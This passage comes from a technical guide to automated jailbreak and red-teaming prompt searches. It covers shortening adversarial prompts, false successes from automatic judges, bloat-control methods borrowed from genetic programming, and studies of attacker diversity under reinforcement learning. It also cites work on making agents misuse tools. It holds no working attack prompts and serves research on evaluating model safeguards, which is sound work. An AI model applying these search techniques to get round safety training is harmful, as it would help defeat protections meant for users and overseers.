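The rule separates harmless cuts from destructive ones well, but it is much less reliable for cuts that do moderate damage. A prompt that worked 80% of the time could drop to 60% after a series of small losses. The risk of wrongly keeping a destructive cut also grows with the number of cuts tested. If a run tests 60 cuts that would each reduce the success rate to 20%, the chance of keeping at least one is about 32%.

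For both reasons, the tester should compare the final minimal form with the original prompt on fresh answers. With 100 answers for each, a fall from 80% to 60% is about three times the standard error of the difference, so the comparison would probably detect it. If the success rate has fallen, the tester can restore the deleted parts one by one, starting with the largest.

Repeating a test corrects only for random variation. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, found a different kind of error when they used delta debugging on models that detect security flaws in code. They could shorten more than 85% of the samples without changing the model's prediction, but the shortened code often no longer contained the flaw. When they counted a detection as correct only if the shortened code still contained the flaw, the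 share of flawed programs that the models correctly detected fell from over 90% to around 60%. A similar error can occur when an adversarial prompt is shortened. If the shortened prompt consistently draws a vague answer that the judge wrongly accepts, it will pass every repeated test.

### Replacing text with neutral filler

Deleting a sentence removes its meaning and shortens the prompt. To separate these effects, the tester can instead replace the sentence with neutral filler of the same length. Suppose a cooking assistant uses cups in 20% of its answers to a question about flour. Adding a 40-token story about a kitchen before the question raises the rate to 70%, while adding 40 tokens about the weather raises it to 30%. Of the 50 percentage points the story adds, 10 come from having any text there and 40 from the story's content.

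If the weather text had lowered the rate to 10%, the story's content would have added 60 points, because it would also have offset a penalty for length. The collapses after large expansions in the contest make such a penalty plausible.

No text is perfectly neutral, so the tester should use several fillers and check that they give similar results. Each filler should match the text it replaces in token count, position and style. Random characters or a single repeated word would be poor choices, since a target might react to their strangeness. The filler also has to leave the request clear, or the target may answer a different question.

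Delta debugging normally deletes parts of a prompt to find which ones are needed, but it can also replace each part with filler. If the prompt stops working when a part is deleted but still works when that part is replaced, the part probably contributed through its length or by keeping other parts of the prompt separate. If the prompt also stops working when the part is replaced, the part's content was needed.

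The closest published example of such a control appears to be one for answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) pairs each harmful request with either a terse refusal or one padded with words that add no content, then gives both kinds to the same judge to check whether its score depends on wordiness. The equivalent test on adversarial prompts would take only a few hundred queries per prompt.

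### Checking that the successes are real

These tests all rely on the judge, and rare successes make even a good judge misleading. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 1% really succeed. The judge recognises all ten, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the 990 failures, or about 30. Of the 40 apparent successes, three quarters are false. In general, the share of apparent successes that are real is

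$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f},$$

where $r$ is the true success rate per candidate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ its false-alarm rate. With the same judge and a true success rate of 50%, only 3% of the apparent successes would be false. A judge that performs well on a balanced test set may therefore still be unsuitable for a search that mostly fails.

Stopping at the first apparent success makes the problem worse. PAIR's usual 30 chains of three attempts give it up to 90 chances on each request. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 3%, the search would report a success on about 94% of requests even against a target that never failed. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster on certain requests and kinds of answer, so the true figure would be lower, but more attempts would still produce more false successes.

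*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran several attacks on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People labeled only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the ratings agrees with the counts.) Some of the attacks drew up to 10,000 answers per request, so false alarms would be expected to accumulate. Four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. That was a hard test, because the first judge had already flagged every answer as harmful.

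The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this reduces an apparent rate of 4% to 1%. The correction doesn't account for real successes that the judge missed.

A false-alarm rate of 3% is not pessimistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. The best, JADES, counted 5.8% of the failures as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in another that contained no outright refusals. The first dataset may have favoured JADES, because the same team created both. On the second dataset, the judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, yet about 35% of the successes it reported were false. The two best judges, JADES and StrongReject, break the decision into smaller questions,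 such as whether the answer is specific. False-alarm rates could be lower in a search where most failures are plain refusals, since those are easier to recognise.

Measured success rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge flagged 0.3% of 12 million answers as unsafe, and another flagged 4.4% of them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers with human labels. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the successes. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack for which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.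 A change of judge could also reverse a comparison between short and long prompts.

### Drift from the original request

A long series of rewrites can also change what the prompt asks for. The question about flour might become a question about the size of a measuring cup. The assistant then mentions cups, and a judge that sees only the evolved prompt and the answer cannot know that the tester wanted a recipe. The judge should always receive the original request. The human annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* read the original request beside each answer.

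It also helps to score the prompt separately from the answer. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker model with one score for how far the answer meets the original objective and another for whether the prompt is coherent and faithful to that objective. They multiply the criteria within each score, so a good result on one can't compensate for a bad result on another. For example, a prompt with 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for faithfulness would get 0.09, whereas averaging would give it 0.5.

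TAP's early pruning removes off-topic prompts during the search, but a tester should also compare the final prompt with the original request. Several small changes can each pass the filter and still add up to a different request, and comparing the final prompt only with its parent may miss this.

### When judge errors depend on length

If the judge errs equally often on every prompt, it adds false successes but needn't favour short or long prompts. Its errors are a more serious problem for a study of length if they are more frequent when the prompt or answer is long. Suppose a short prompt and a padded one each succeed 10% of the time, but the padded one draws longer answers. If the judge wrongly counts as successes 3% of the short prompt's failures and 8% of the padded one's, the measured success rates are 12.7% and 17.2%. The padding appears to help, so a search would select for it.

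Some evidence suggests that judges behave like this. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, refusals ranged from 6 to 95 words, and longer refusals tended to get higher harm scores (correlation 0.208). Long refusals may also contain more questionable content, so this doesn't prove that the judge reacted to length. *TRACE* (2026) studies detectors that check an answer while the model is still writing it. A longer answer gives such a detector more chances to raise an alarm, and false alarms can be concentrated on long answers even when the overall rate looks acceptable.

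Mura and colleagues' comparison of two judges suggests that judges may disagree more about attacks with long prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates measured by the HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4 judge differed by about one percentage point or less for GCG and for Mura and colleagues' own attack, both of which use short prompts. For SAA, which uses a long template, the success rate was 57.9% with the classifier and 45.1% with GPT-4. However, SAA is only one attack with long prompts, and its answers may be hard to judge for some other reason.

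*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) points out that the length of the generated answer, which limits how much the judge can read, also affects the success rate, and that researchers have no common standard for it. The paper recommends letting the model finish its answer and reporting results from several judges. If two judges each wrongly flagged 3% of failed attacks as successes, and their errors were independent, both would flag the same failed attack about once in 1,100 cases. In practice judges share some of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

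The most direct check is to have people label random samples of the answers the judge flagged as successes, with separate samples for short and long prompts. With 100 answers in each sample, the estimate of precision has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. If 60 of the flagged successes from short prompts are real but only 30 of those from long prompts are, the tester should correct each group's success rate separately before deciding whether the added text helped. Labeling answers flagged as failures, also sampled by prompt length, would show whether the judge misses more real successes in one group too.

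## Controlling length during the search

If tests show that much of the added text does nothing, a tester can change the search so that it adds less. Genetic programming offers many methods for this, from mild ones that only reject very long candidates to intrusive ones that fix how many candidates of each length the population may contain. All of them can fail, and a method that suits a population of 500 programs may not suit a search that keeps ten prompts.

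### Limits on length

A hard limit rejects any candidate above a set length, such as 600 tokens. The program can count tokens before it queries the target, so the check takes almost no compute. A limit also prevents a single very long rewrite from using too much of the budget, so it is worth having even when another method is the main control on length.

Many genetic programming systems discard a child that exceeds the length limit and copy its parent into the next generation instead. Poli and colleagues explain that this favours candidates just under the limit, because their children exceed it most often and so they are copied unchanged most often. Suppose a search has a 600-token limit, each rewrite adds or removes 50 tokens with equal probability, and 40% of rewrites keep the parent's score. A 300-token prompt passes its score on to 40% of its children. Every addition to a 580-token prompt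 exceeds the limit, so half of its children are exact copies, and 70% of its children keep its score. The population then crowds towards the limit, and a tester will see a cluster of prompts just below it and many children identical to their parents.

When a child exceeds the length limit, the program can admit it with a fitness of zero, so that selection removes it in the next round, or repeat the operation with the same parent or a new one. A prompt search should abandon a parent after a few failed attempts, because a model that always lengthens text will never produce a valid child from a parent near the limit. Truncating the child is riskier because it may remove the request if that comes at the end.

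A limit that is too tight can exclude every good solution. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. If delta debugging has reduced earlier prompts to about 200 tokens, the limit should be between 300 and 600 tokens.

The unit used to limit length also matters. In genetic programming, a limit on depth fills the population with bushy trees whose branches nearly all reach the limit, while a limit on the number of nodes produces thin, stringy trees. Limiting the number of sentences in a prompt would probably lead to longer sentences, so tokens are the safer unit.

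### Operators that add less text

A tester can also change the operators. Size-fair crossover measures a random branch in the first parent, then takes a branch from the second parent that isn't much bigger. One mutation operator from 1993 keeps a child from being more than 15% deeper than its parent. Others always shrink the program. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller branch from inside it, and shrink mutation replaces a branch with a single end node.

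These operators have simple equivalents for prompts. Crossover can swap sentences of similar length. The program can instruct the rewriting model to stay within 15% of the parent's length and can discard any rewrite outside that range. A version of hoist mutation could replace a paragraph with one of its own sentences. GPTFuzzer already has an operator that shortens templates, so its users only need to change how often it runs. If the other operators add 10% on average and the shortening operator removes 30%, using it for a quarter of all rewrites brings the average change to zero.

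This approach treats the cause directly when most of the growth comes from rewriting. It doesn't stop growth from selection, which is why programs in Langdon's competing populations still grew under length-neutral mutation. Selection is causing growth in a prompt search if the lengths recorded in the log show that children are no longer than their parents on average, but surviving candidates are longer than discarded ones.

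### Breaking ties by length

The next method leaves the operators unchanged and breaks fitness ties during selection by choosing the shorter candidate. Genetic programming researchers call this lexicographic parsimony pressure. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, describe it as one of two forms of length control common in theoretical work. The other treats fitness and size as separate objectives.

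Tie-breaking needs no coefficient and never ranks a shorter text above one with a higher measured score. In the four-candidate population used earlier, with lengths of 50, 100, 150 and 200 units and fitness values of 2, 4, 5 and 5, it ranks the 150-unit candidate above the 200-unit one and changes nothing else.

Breaking ties in favor of the shorter prompt works only if ties are common. Ties are common when a judge gives whole-number scores or a simple pass or fail, but AutoDAN's fitness is a log-probability, which almost never ties. Rounding the scores creates ties, but the tester then has to decide how much fitness to give up for a shorter prompt, as with a length penalty.

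Small samples cause the opposite problem, because they produce ties between prompts that aren't equally good. Suppose a long cooking prompt makes the assistant use cups 70% of the time, a short one does so 50% of the time, and the search tries each on four questions. The short prompt scores higher by luck in 17% of comparisons, and the two tie in another 24%. If ties go to the shorter prompt, the worse prompt wins about 40% of the time. When prompts get shorter while their success rate on fresh answers falls, tie-breaking on small samples is a likely reason.

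### When tie-breaking blocks the search

Tie-breaking can also stop a search from reaching a good solution. Suppose the cooking assistant uses cups only when the prompt contains two particular sentences, one mentioning an old family cookbook and one asking to keep its units. Either sentence alone leaves the score unchanged. A search that adds one sentence at a time must first accept a longer prompt with the same score, and tie-breaking rejects that prompt.

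*Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves that this can happen in a problem called +c-Majority. A candidate is a tree whose end nodes carry symbols. Each of $n$ variables has a positive and a negative symbol. A variable earns one point if the tree contains at least $c$ more of its positive symbols than of its negative ones. With $c = 2$ and no negative symbols, a variable's first positive symbol earns nothing and its second earns the point.

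The search keeps a single candidate and inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol at a time. With tie-breaking, the search never reaches the top score if $c$ is greater than 1 and the starting tree has fewer symbols than there are variables. A variable with no positive symbol can't get its first one by insertion, because that would make the tree larger without raising the score. It could get one if the search replaced a spare symbol, but there are never enough spare symbols for every variable that needs one.

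Kötzing and colleagues also ran the search 100 times for each problem size, with $c = 2$ and larger starting trees. With tie-breaking, the search never found the optimum within a million evaluations, but without it, the search found the optimum in roughly $28\,n\log n$ evaluations.

Their second algorithm fixes this with crossover. It starts with a population of random trees, joins two whole trees, trims the result with the same tie-breaking search, and keeps it if it is at least as fit as the first parent. Each variable scores by chance in some of the random trees, so joining the trees brings in all the symbols that the variable needs at once. This algorithm almost always solves the problem in at most about $n\log^3 n$ steps.

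Controlling length by tie-breaking helps in two related problems. In the first, a variable scores if at least two thirds of its symbols are positive. The search succeeded both with and without tie-breaking, but took about three and a half times as many evaluations without it. The second problem adds a bonus for larger majorities, so extra symbols keep raising the score by smaller and smaller amounts. Without tie-breaking, the tree grows so fast that some variables almost certainly never score, but with it the search almost certainly gets every variable to score in a reasonable time.

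The structure of the trees does not matter in these problems, and Kötzing and colleagues note that plain lists of symbols would work as well. This makes the problems more similar to prompt search than most problems studied with program trees. The main difference from prompt search is that a language model can add two related sentences in one rewrite, so a prompt search is less likely to get permanently stuck. The risk of getting stuck is greatest for operators that change one word or sentence at a time. A tester can check for this by running the search with and without tie-breaking on the same number of queries and comparing the best scores.

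### A penalty for length

A linear penalty affects every comparison. The search selects on

$$g(x) = f(x) - c\,\ell(x),$$

where $f$ is the original fitness, $\ell$ the length and $c$ the parsimony coefficient. The program still needs the original fitness to decide whether a prompt has succeeded.

The coefficient $c$ is hard to choose. Poli and colleagues warn that if it is too small, programs still bloat wildly, and if it is too large, the search produces tiny, useless programs. On a judge's scale from 0 to 1, even a coefficient of 0.001 per token cuts the fitness of a 600-token prompt from 0.9 to 0.3. The prompt then ranks below a 20-token prompt whose fitness drops only from 0.35 to 0.33. A sign of excessive pressure is that the mean length falls towards that of the bare request while the fitness before the penalty also falls. Suitable values depend heavily on the problem and the search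 settings, so a coefficient from one study may not work in another.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* subtracts two points per token from a prompt's fitness, partly to discourage long prompts that transfer poorly between models. The search also limits prompts to between three and seven tokens, so the longest prompt loses only eight points more than the shortest, while the main term in the fitness can reach thousands of points. The penalty therefore does little more than break ties, and the hard limit keeps the prompts short.

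### Covariant parsimony pressure

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, replaced the fixed coefficient with one that the program recalculates in every generation. The derivation starts from Price's theorem. When parents are selected in proportion to the penalised fitness $g$, selection changes the mean length by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, g)}{\bar g} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f - c\,\bar\ell}.$$

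This is zero when

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The coefficient $c$ is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from length. Subtracting $c\,\ell$ from fitness removes the average advantage of longer candidates, so selection favors candidates that score well for their length.

In the four-candidate population, the covariance is 62.5 and the variance is 3,125, so $c$ is 0.02. The penalised fitness values are 1, 2, 2 and 1. The two middle candidates therefore each have a one-in-three chance of selection, and the other two each have a one-in-six chance. The mean length after selection is 125, the same as before.

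That holds the population steady only if rewriting doesn't change length. If each rewrite adds 10%, the children average 137.5 units. To bring them back to 125, selection has to lower the parents' mean to $125/1.1$, or 113.6. For any target mean $m$ among the parents, setting the change in length equal to $m - \bar\ell$ gives

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f) - (m-\bar\ell)\,\bar f}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell) - (m-\bar\ell)\,\bar\ell}.$$

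With $m = 113.6$, the coefficient is about 0.024. The table shows what this costs in fitness.

| | No penalty | $c = 0.02$ | $c \approx 0.024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the parents | 140.6 | 125 | 113.6 |
| Mean length after rewriting adds 10% | 154.7 | 137.5 | 125 |
| Mean original fitness of the parents | 4.38 | 4.17 | 4.02 |

The population's mean fitness before selection is 4, and selection without a length penalty raises it by 0.38. With the larger penalty coefficient, it rises by only 0.02, because nearly all of the selection pressure goes to cancelling the growth from rewriting. Changing the instruction to the rewriting model would prevent that growth with a much smaller loss of fitness gain.

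The formula also can't separate useful growth from bloat, so it cancels the whole advantage of longer candidates even when their extra text is the reason they score well. A variable target can help. Poli and colleagues show 500-generation runs on the multiplexer problem in which the mean size followed a constant target, a rising line or a sine wave. In another set of runs, they applied no control until the mean reached 250 nodes and then held it there. Delaying control in this way would suit a prompt search that starts from a one-line request, because the first useful additions would not be penalized.

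If longer prompts score worse, the covariance is negative and the formula rewards length, so a tester who only wants to prevent growth should set $c$ to zero. The formula is exact only when no penalised fitness is negative and candidates are selected in proportion to fitness, whereas many prompt searches keep the top few candidates. If the search keeps the best two of the four, their mean length is 175 for any coefficient below 0.01, 125 between 0.01 and 0.03, and 75 above that. Because the mean length changes in jumps, the tester has to adjust the coefficient by trial.

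### Removing long candidates at random

The Tarpeian method sets the fitness of some randomly chosen longer-than-average candidates to zero. The program doesn't need to run these candidates, so the method saves evaluations as well as limiting growth. This is an advantage for prompts, since queries to the target are often the main expense.

In the four-candidate population, the 150-unit and 200-unit candidates are longer than average. If the program removes each with a probability of one in three, the parents' expected mean length falls from 140.6 to 127.3 units, and the search saves a sixth of its queries on average. But the result varies between generations. The program removes both candidates in one generation in nine, and the mean then falls to 83.3 units.

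The method ignores quality, so it can discard the best new prompt before testing it. The risk is highest in small populations and in searches where the useful prompts are long. Signs of this problem are a mean length that fluctuates sharply and a best score that improves more slowly than in a run without length control. Protecting the best prompt found so far limits the damage, but doesn't save a better one that the program discards untested.

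### Selecting for score and brevity separately

Two-objective selection does not require deciding how much extra fitness justifies a given increase in length. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both fitness and length and better on at least one. Among the four candidates, the 150-unit one dominates the 200-unit one because it is shorter and equally fit. No candidate dominates any of the remaining three, so they form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises.

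The front shows the tester how much fitness is lost with each reduction in length, but very short candidates are hard to remove. The 50-unit candidate survives with a fitness of only 2 because no shorter candidate exists to dominate it. A prompt search could fill up with variants of the bare request in the same way. A tester can detect this by checking how many survivors score no better than the seed.

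In *MOPrompt*, Câmara, Luz and colleagues tested the approach on prompts that ask a model whether a Portuguese film review is positive or negative. Each search had ten prompts and ran for ten generations, with GPT-4o mini doing the rewriting. Among equally good compromises, the program favoured those with few similar neighbours. The baseline used the same rewriting instructions but selected on accuracy alone. The table compares its best prompt with the most accurate prompt on each Pareto front. A few-shot test supplies examples with the instruction, unlike a zero-shot test.

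| Model and test | Accuracy only | Accuracy and length | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, few-shot | 82%, 20 tokens | 81%, 13 tokens | 35% |
| Gemma-2B, zero-shot | 87%, 19 tokens | 85%, 12 tokens | 37% |
| Sabiazinho-3, few-shot | 97%, 16 tokens | 97%, 11 tokens | 31% |
| Sabiazinho-3, zero-shot | 96%, 18 tokens | 96%, 11 tokens | 39% |

Both searches already included instructions to keep prompts short, and selection shortened the prompts further. Using the shortest prompts on the fronts, at 10 tokens, lowered accuracy by another five or six points for Gemma-2B but only one for Sabiazinho-3.

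Câmara and colleagues conclude that the two-objective search finds better prompts, but its prompts were shorter, and their accuracy was the same or slightly lower. The test used only 100 reviews, so a difference of one or two percentage points means one or two reviews, and the same reviews were used to guide the search and measure the final accuracy. The longest prompt in the comparison had just 20 tokens, so the result is encouraging for short instructions but provides little evidence about adversarial prompts of several hundred tokens.

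### Fixing the distribution of lengths

Operator equalisation, which Dignum and Poli proposed in 2008, controls the whole distribution of candidate sizes. It sorts candidates into bins by size and sets a target number for each bin. It accepts a child if its bin has room and usually rejects it otherwise.

Later versions set each bin's target in proportion to the fitness of its candidates. If the next population has 16 places and each of the four candidates represents one bin, their fitness values of 2, 4, 5 and 5 give the bins 2, 4, 5 and 5 places. A sixth child of 200 units is accepted only if it is fitter than the others in its bin. A child of 220 units falls outside all the bins, and the program creates a new bin for it only if it is the best candidate found so far, so the range of lengths grows only when fitness improves. In genetic programming, this method has produced runs that were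 essentially free of bloat.

The drawback of length bins is that the program rejects some of the children it generates. When acceptance depends on fitness, the program has to test a child before rejecting it, which uses at least one query. With fixed targets, it can reject a child on length alone, but the tester has to choose the right length distribution in advance. Bins also need a large population, and PAIR and TAP keep too few prompts for them to work. Adding a length axis to Rainbow Teaming's archive would have much the same effect as using bins. If the share of accepted children keeps falling, the targets no longer fit the lengths the operators produce.

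### Searching by deletion

A search can also control length by allowing only mutations that delete tokens. PromptQuine, the system in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, starts with copies of an existing prompt, and its only mutation deletes one to four tokens at random. Its fitness function measures task performance and doesn't reward brevity.

Accuracy after pruning depends more on which tokens are deleted than on how many. The original prompts, each with one worked example, averaged 69.6% accuracy on six classification tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PromptQuine removed 52.9% of their tokens and raised the average to 77.5%. A simpler search, which went through the prompt from left to right and accepted deletions that lowered accuracy only slightly, removed 60.2% and reached 74.8%. Two tools that compress prompts without searching averaged 68.1% and 55.7%, both below the original.

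The gains show that inherited text can be harmful as well as useless, which none of the methods for preventing growth would reveal. But the shortened prompts often read as gibberish, and the result depends on the starting text. On one task, final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on the template. The paper suggests also adding or replacing tokens, but warns that selection might discard such changes before they become useful. The same problem occurs in +c-Majority, where progress requires a step that brings no immediate gain.

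### Comparing the methods

In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006), Sean Luke and Liviu Panait combined nine of these methods with an ordinary limit on tree depth and tested the combinations on four problems. Combining the limit with a method that penalizes size generally worked better than using either alone. This supports keeping a hard length limit in a prompt search whatever other methods the tester adds, although no language model rewrote the trees in their experiments.

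Software testing offers a closer precedent, because its searches also look for inputs that expose faults. In *Handling Test Length Bloat* (2013), Gordon Fraser and Andrea Arcuri studied evolved tests made up of sequences of function calls. Some growth is useful because a longer test can reach more of the code, but they found that these tests also bloat. They tried combinations of control techniques and found that the choice of technique was important for the search to work well. Their test generator, EvoSuite, also removes unnecessary calls after the search.

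### During the search or afterwards?

Shortening prompts after the search, for example with delta debugging, lets the search use long candidates to reach better ones. It also shows how each cut affects a particular prompt. Controlling length during the search can save tokens and may find a short prompt with different wording, whereas deletion can only remove text from the long prompt.

The number of queries needed to shorten prompts after the search depends on how many prompts the tester needs. A search with 50 prompts and 20 generations produces 1,000 candidates. Keeping their average length at 200 tokens instead of 600 saves 400,000 tokens if the search tests each candidate once, and more if it repeats tests. Delta debugging on the earlier example of 32 necessary sentences takes 620 queries if the tester repeats each test ten times. Shortening two such prompts would therefore take 1,240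 queries, more than the entire search with one test per candidate. Prompts with a lot of removable text take fewer queries, but shortening an archive of thousands would still take many.

It is often sensible to control length mildly during the search and then carefully shorten the few prompts that the tester will report. Testers who want stronger control need evidence that it does no harm on any task, because an average across tasks can hide losses on some of them, as it did when Liu and colleagues added length control to GEPA.

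### Choosing a method

The tester should begin with a generous hard limit that never replaces a rejected child with its parent, run the search several times without other control, and use the log to split the growth into rewriting and selection. The next step depends on the result:

- If the prompts barely grow, leave the search alone. Any excess length is inherited, so change the seed or shorten the final prompts.
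- If most of the growth comes from rewriting, change the instruction or use a shortening operator more often.
- If it comes from selection and scores often tie, break ties by length, but only after testing each candidate on enough questions to make the ties meaningful.
- If it comes from selection and scores rarely tie, use the covariant penalty, and allow some growth first if the seed is short.
- If the acceptable trade-off between success and length is unknown, use two-objective selection.
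- If queries are scarce and the population is large, try the Tarpeian method.

After adding any length control, the tester should compare several controlled and uncontrolled runs with the same number of queries, scoring the best prompts on fresh answers. If the controlled runs do clearly worse, the control probably removed some text that was useful to the search, and it is better to loosen the control and shorten the prompts after the search.

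## Checking whether length skews which weaknesses are found

Searches with and without length control can reach the same best score but find different weaknesses, which matters to a developer who plans to train the model on the results. Length could bias a search in several ways. The published evidence is consistent with such a bias but doesn't separate it from other effects.

### How length could bias a search

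When a tester's budget is a fixed number of tokens, longer prompts allow fewer tests. A million input tokens covers 1,000 tests with 1,000-token prompts or 10,000 tests with 100-token prompts. If one prompt in 2,000 triggers a particular failure, whatever its length, the search with long prompts has a 39% chance of finding that failure and the search with short prompts has a 99% chance. The gap narrows if answers also count toward the budget. If every answer takes 300 tokens and all tokens count equally, a million tokens covers 769 long tests or 2,500 short ones, and the chances are 32% and 71%. If the budget is a fixed number of queries, prompt length doesn't affect the chance of finding the failure.

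A long prompt can use more input tokens when the target is an AI agent, because agents work through tools in many steps. In *T-MAP* (2026), a search for prompts that make agents misuse their tools, the agent chooses each step from the original prompt and everything it has done and observed so far. A 1,000-token prompt therefore accounts for 10,000 input tokens over ten steps, although the tool results may take up even more.

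A successful framing can also crowd out others. Suppose a story about a grandmother's kitchen makes the cooking assistant use cups 80% of the time, and a short question about an American recipe does so 60% of the time. If the search keeps ten prompts and the rewriting model produces ten versions of the story that work equally well, the search drops the short question, even though it exposes a separate weakness. This biases the search towards long prompts only if the more successful framing is long.

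Finally, a search may never test short inputs. The assistant might switch to cups whenever a question has fewer than five words, but a search that starts from a 300-word story and rarely shortens anything would not discover this. Researchers can judge how serious the gap is by counting the short prompts in the log. If only 20 of 1,000 tests used prompts under 100 tokens and all 20 failed, the true success rate of such prompts could still be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

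On the other hand, some weaknesses may exist only in long inputs. The cooking assistant might keep to grams in a short conversation but lose track of the rule after 5,000 words of recipes, and a tight length limit would hide that. In results from Mura and colleagues, R2D2, a model that its developers had trained on adversarial prompts, was weaker against paragraph-long rewrites than against small edits, but evidently because of something other than their length. TAP and PAIR, which produce the paragraph-long rewrites, succeeded on 78.6% and 57.2% of requests. Mura and colleagues' own method, which swaps single words and barely lengthens the request, succeeded on 22.0%. AutoDAN's prompts are much longer than any of these and succeeded on just 8.8%.

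### Two studies of attacker diversity

Two November 2026 studies by Chris Tava of Microsoft measured prompt length and variety together. The attackers were language models trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack Phi-4-mini. For each of 96 harmful requests, the attacker wrote 16 prompts, the target answered them and a classifier judged the answers. Each prompt scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then raised the probability of prompts that scored above the average for their request. After every two attacker updates, one target update trained Phi-4-mini to refuse the prompts that had worked. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

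To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests after every update. An embedding model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. Tava then calculated the average distance between prompts written for the same request. The measure, called attack diversity retention, compares the trained attacker with the untrained one:

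$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average distance for request $b$ after $u$ updates. A value of 1 means that the attacker's prompts are as varied as before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread. Tava decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% interval was below 0.75 and the attacker still worked well.

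All three runs met that standard at the final check, and none did at the two earlier ones. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143. Meanwhile, the success rate of the attacker's first prompt against the untrained target rose from at most 4% of the 26 requests to between 58% and 81%. In two runs, diversity rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, before it declined. Tava saw intermediate results that were already below the threshold before choosing when to stop, so the final results look somewhat more certain than they are.

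Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause with three new runs of 24 attacker updates. One repeated the original procedure, one never trained the target, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller. The table shows all six runs after the last update. Length growth is the mean prompt length divided by its starting value, which was between 209 and 222 characters.

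| Run | Length growth | Diversity retained | Retained after matching for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, run 1 | 1.89× | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| First study, run 2 | 1.16× | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| First study, run 3 | 2.07× | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Second study, original procedure | 1.4× | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Second study, untrained target | 1.9× | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Second study, half learning rate | 1.7× | 0.71 | 0.84 |

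Diversity fell in every run, but the runs whose prompts grew more did not always lose more. The run whose prompts grew least lost 40% of its diversity, slightly more than the run whose prompts doubled in length.

Leaving the target untrained made the attacker narrow sooner. After 12 updates, that run retained 0.50 of its diversity, compared with 0.89 under the original procedure, though the two runs ended at similar levels. Tava concludes that training the target delays the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. But each procedure was run only once, and the first two runs of the second study already differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their procedures were still identical.

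### Matching for length

Longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, even when the attacker's strategies haven't changed. Before training in Tava's first study, the shortest third of prompt pairs had an average embedding distance of 0.239 to 0.261, and the longest third had 0.196 to 0.208. An attacker that only became wordier would therefore seem to lose diversity.

To account for length, Tava sorted the pairs into three length bands and compared the trained and untrained attackers within each band. Tava then combined the results, weighting each band by the untrained attacker's share of pairs in it.

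Suppose there are only two length bands, and the untrained attacker's pairs are half short, with an average distance of 0.25, and half long, with an average of 0.20. The overall average is 0.225. After training, only 10% of pairs are short, and the average distance has dropped to 0.20 for short pairs and 0.16 for long ones. The new overall average is 0.164, so the attacker seems to retain 0.73 of its diversity. Weighting the two bands equally, as they were before training, gives an average of 0.18 and a retention of 0.80. The shift towards long prompts accounts for the difference between 0.73 and 0.80, and the remaining loss of 0.20 happened among prompts of similar length.

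In the first study, matching removed 18% to 24% of the measured loss. In the second, it removed about 11% in the run with the untrained target, 29% under the original procedure and 46% at half the learning rate. In all six runs, the matched estimate and its 95% interval were below 1, so length doesn't appear to explain the whole loss. But most of the intervals extend above 0.75, so the remaining loss could be less than a quarter.

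The size of the correction is also uncertain. When Tava drew a fresh sample of prompts from the attacker trained under the original procedure, matching raised that attacker's retention by about 0.02 instead of 0.13. One reason is that few short pairs remained late in training. In two runs of the first study, at least 92% of the pairs were in the longest band from the eleventh update on. That band has no upper limit, so the trained attacker's prompts within it could still be longer than the untrained attacker's, and matching may correct too little.

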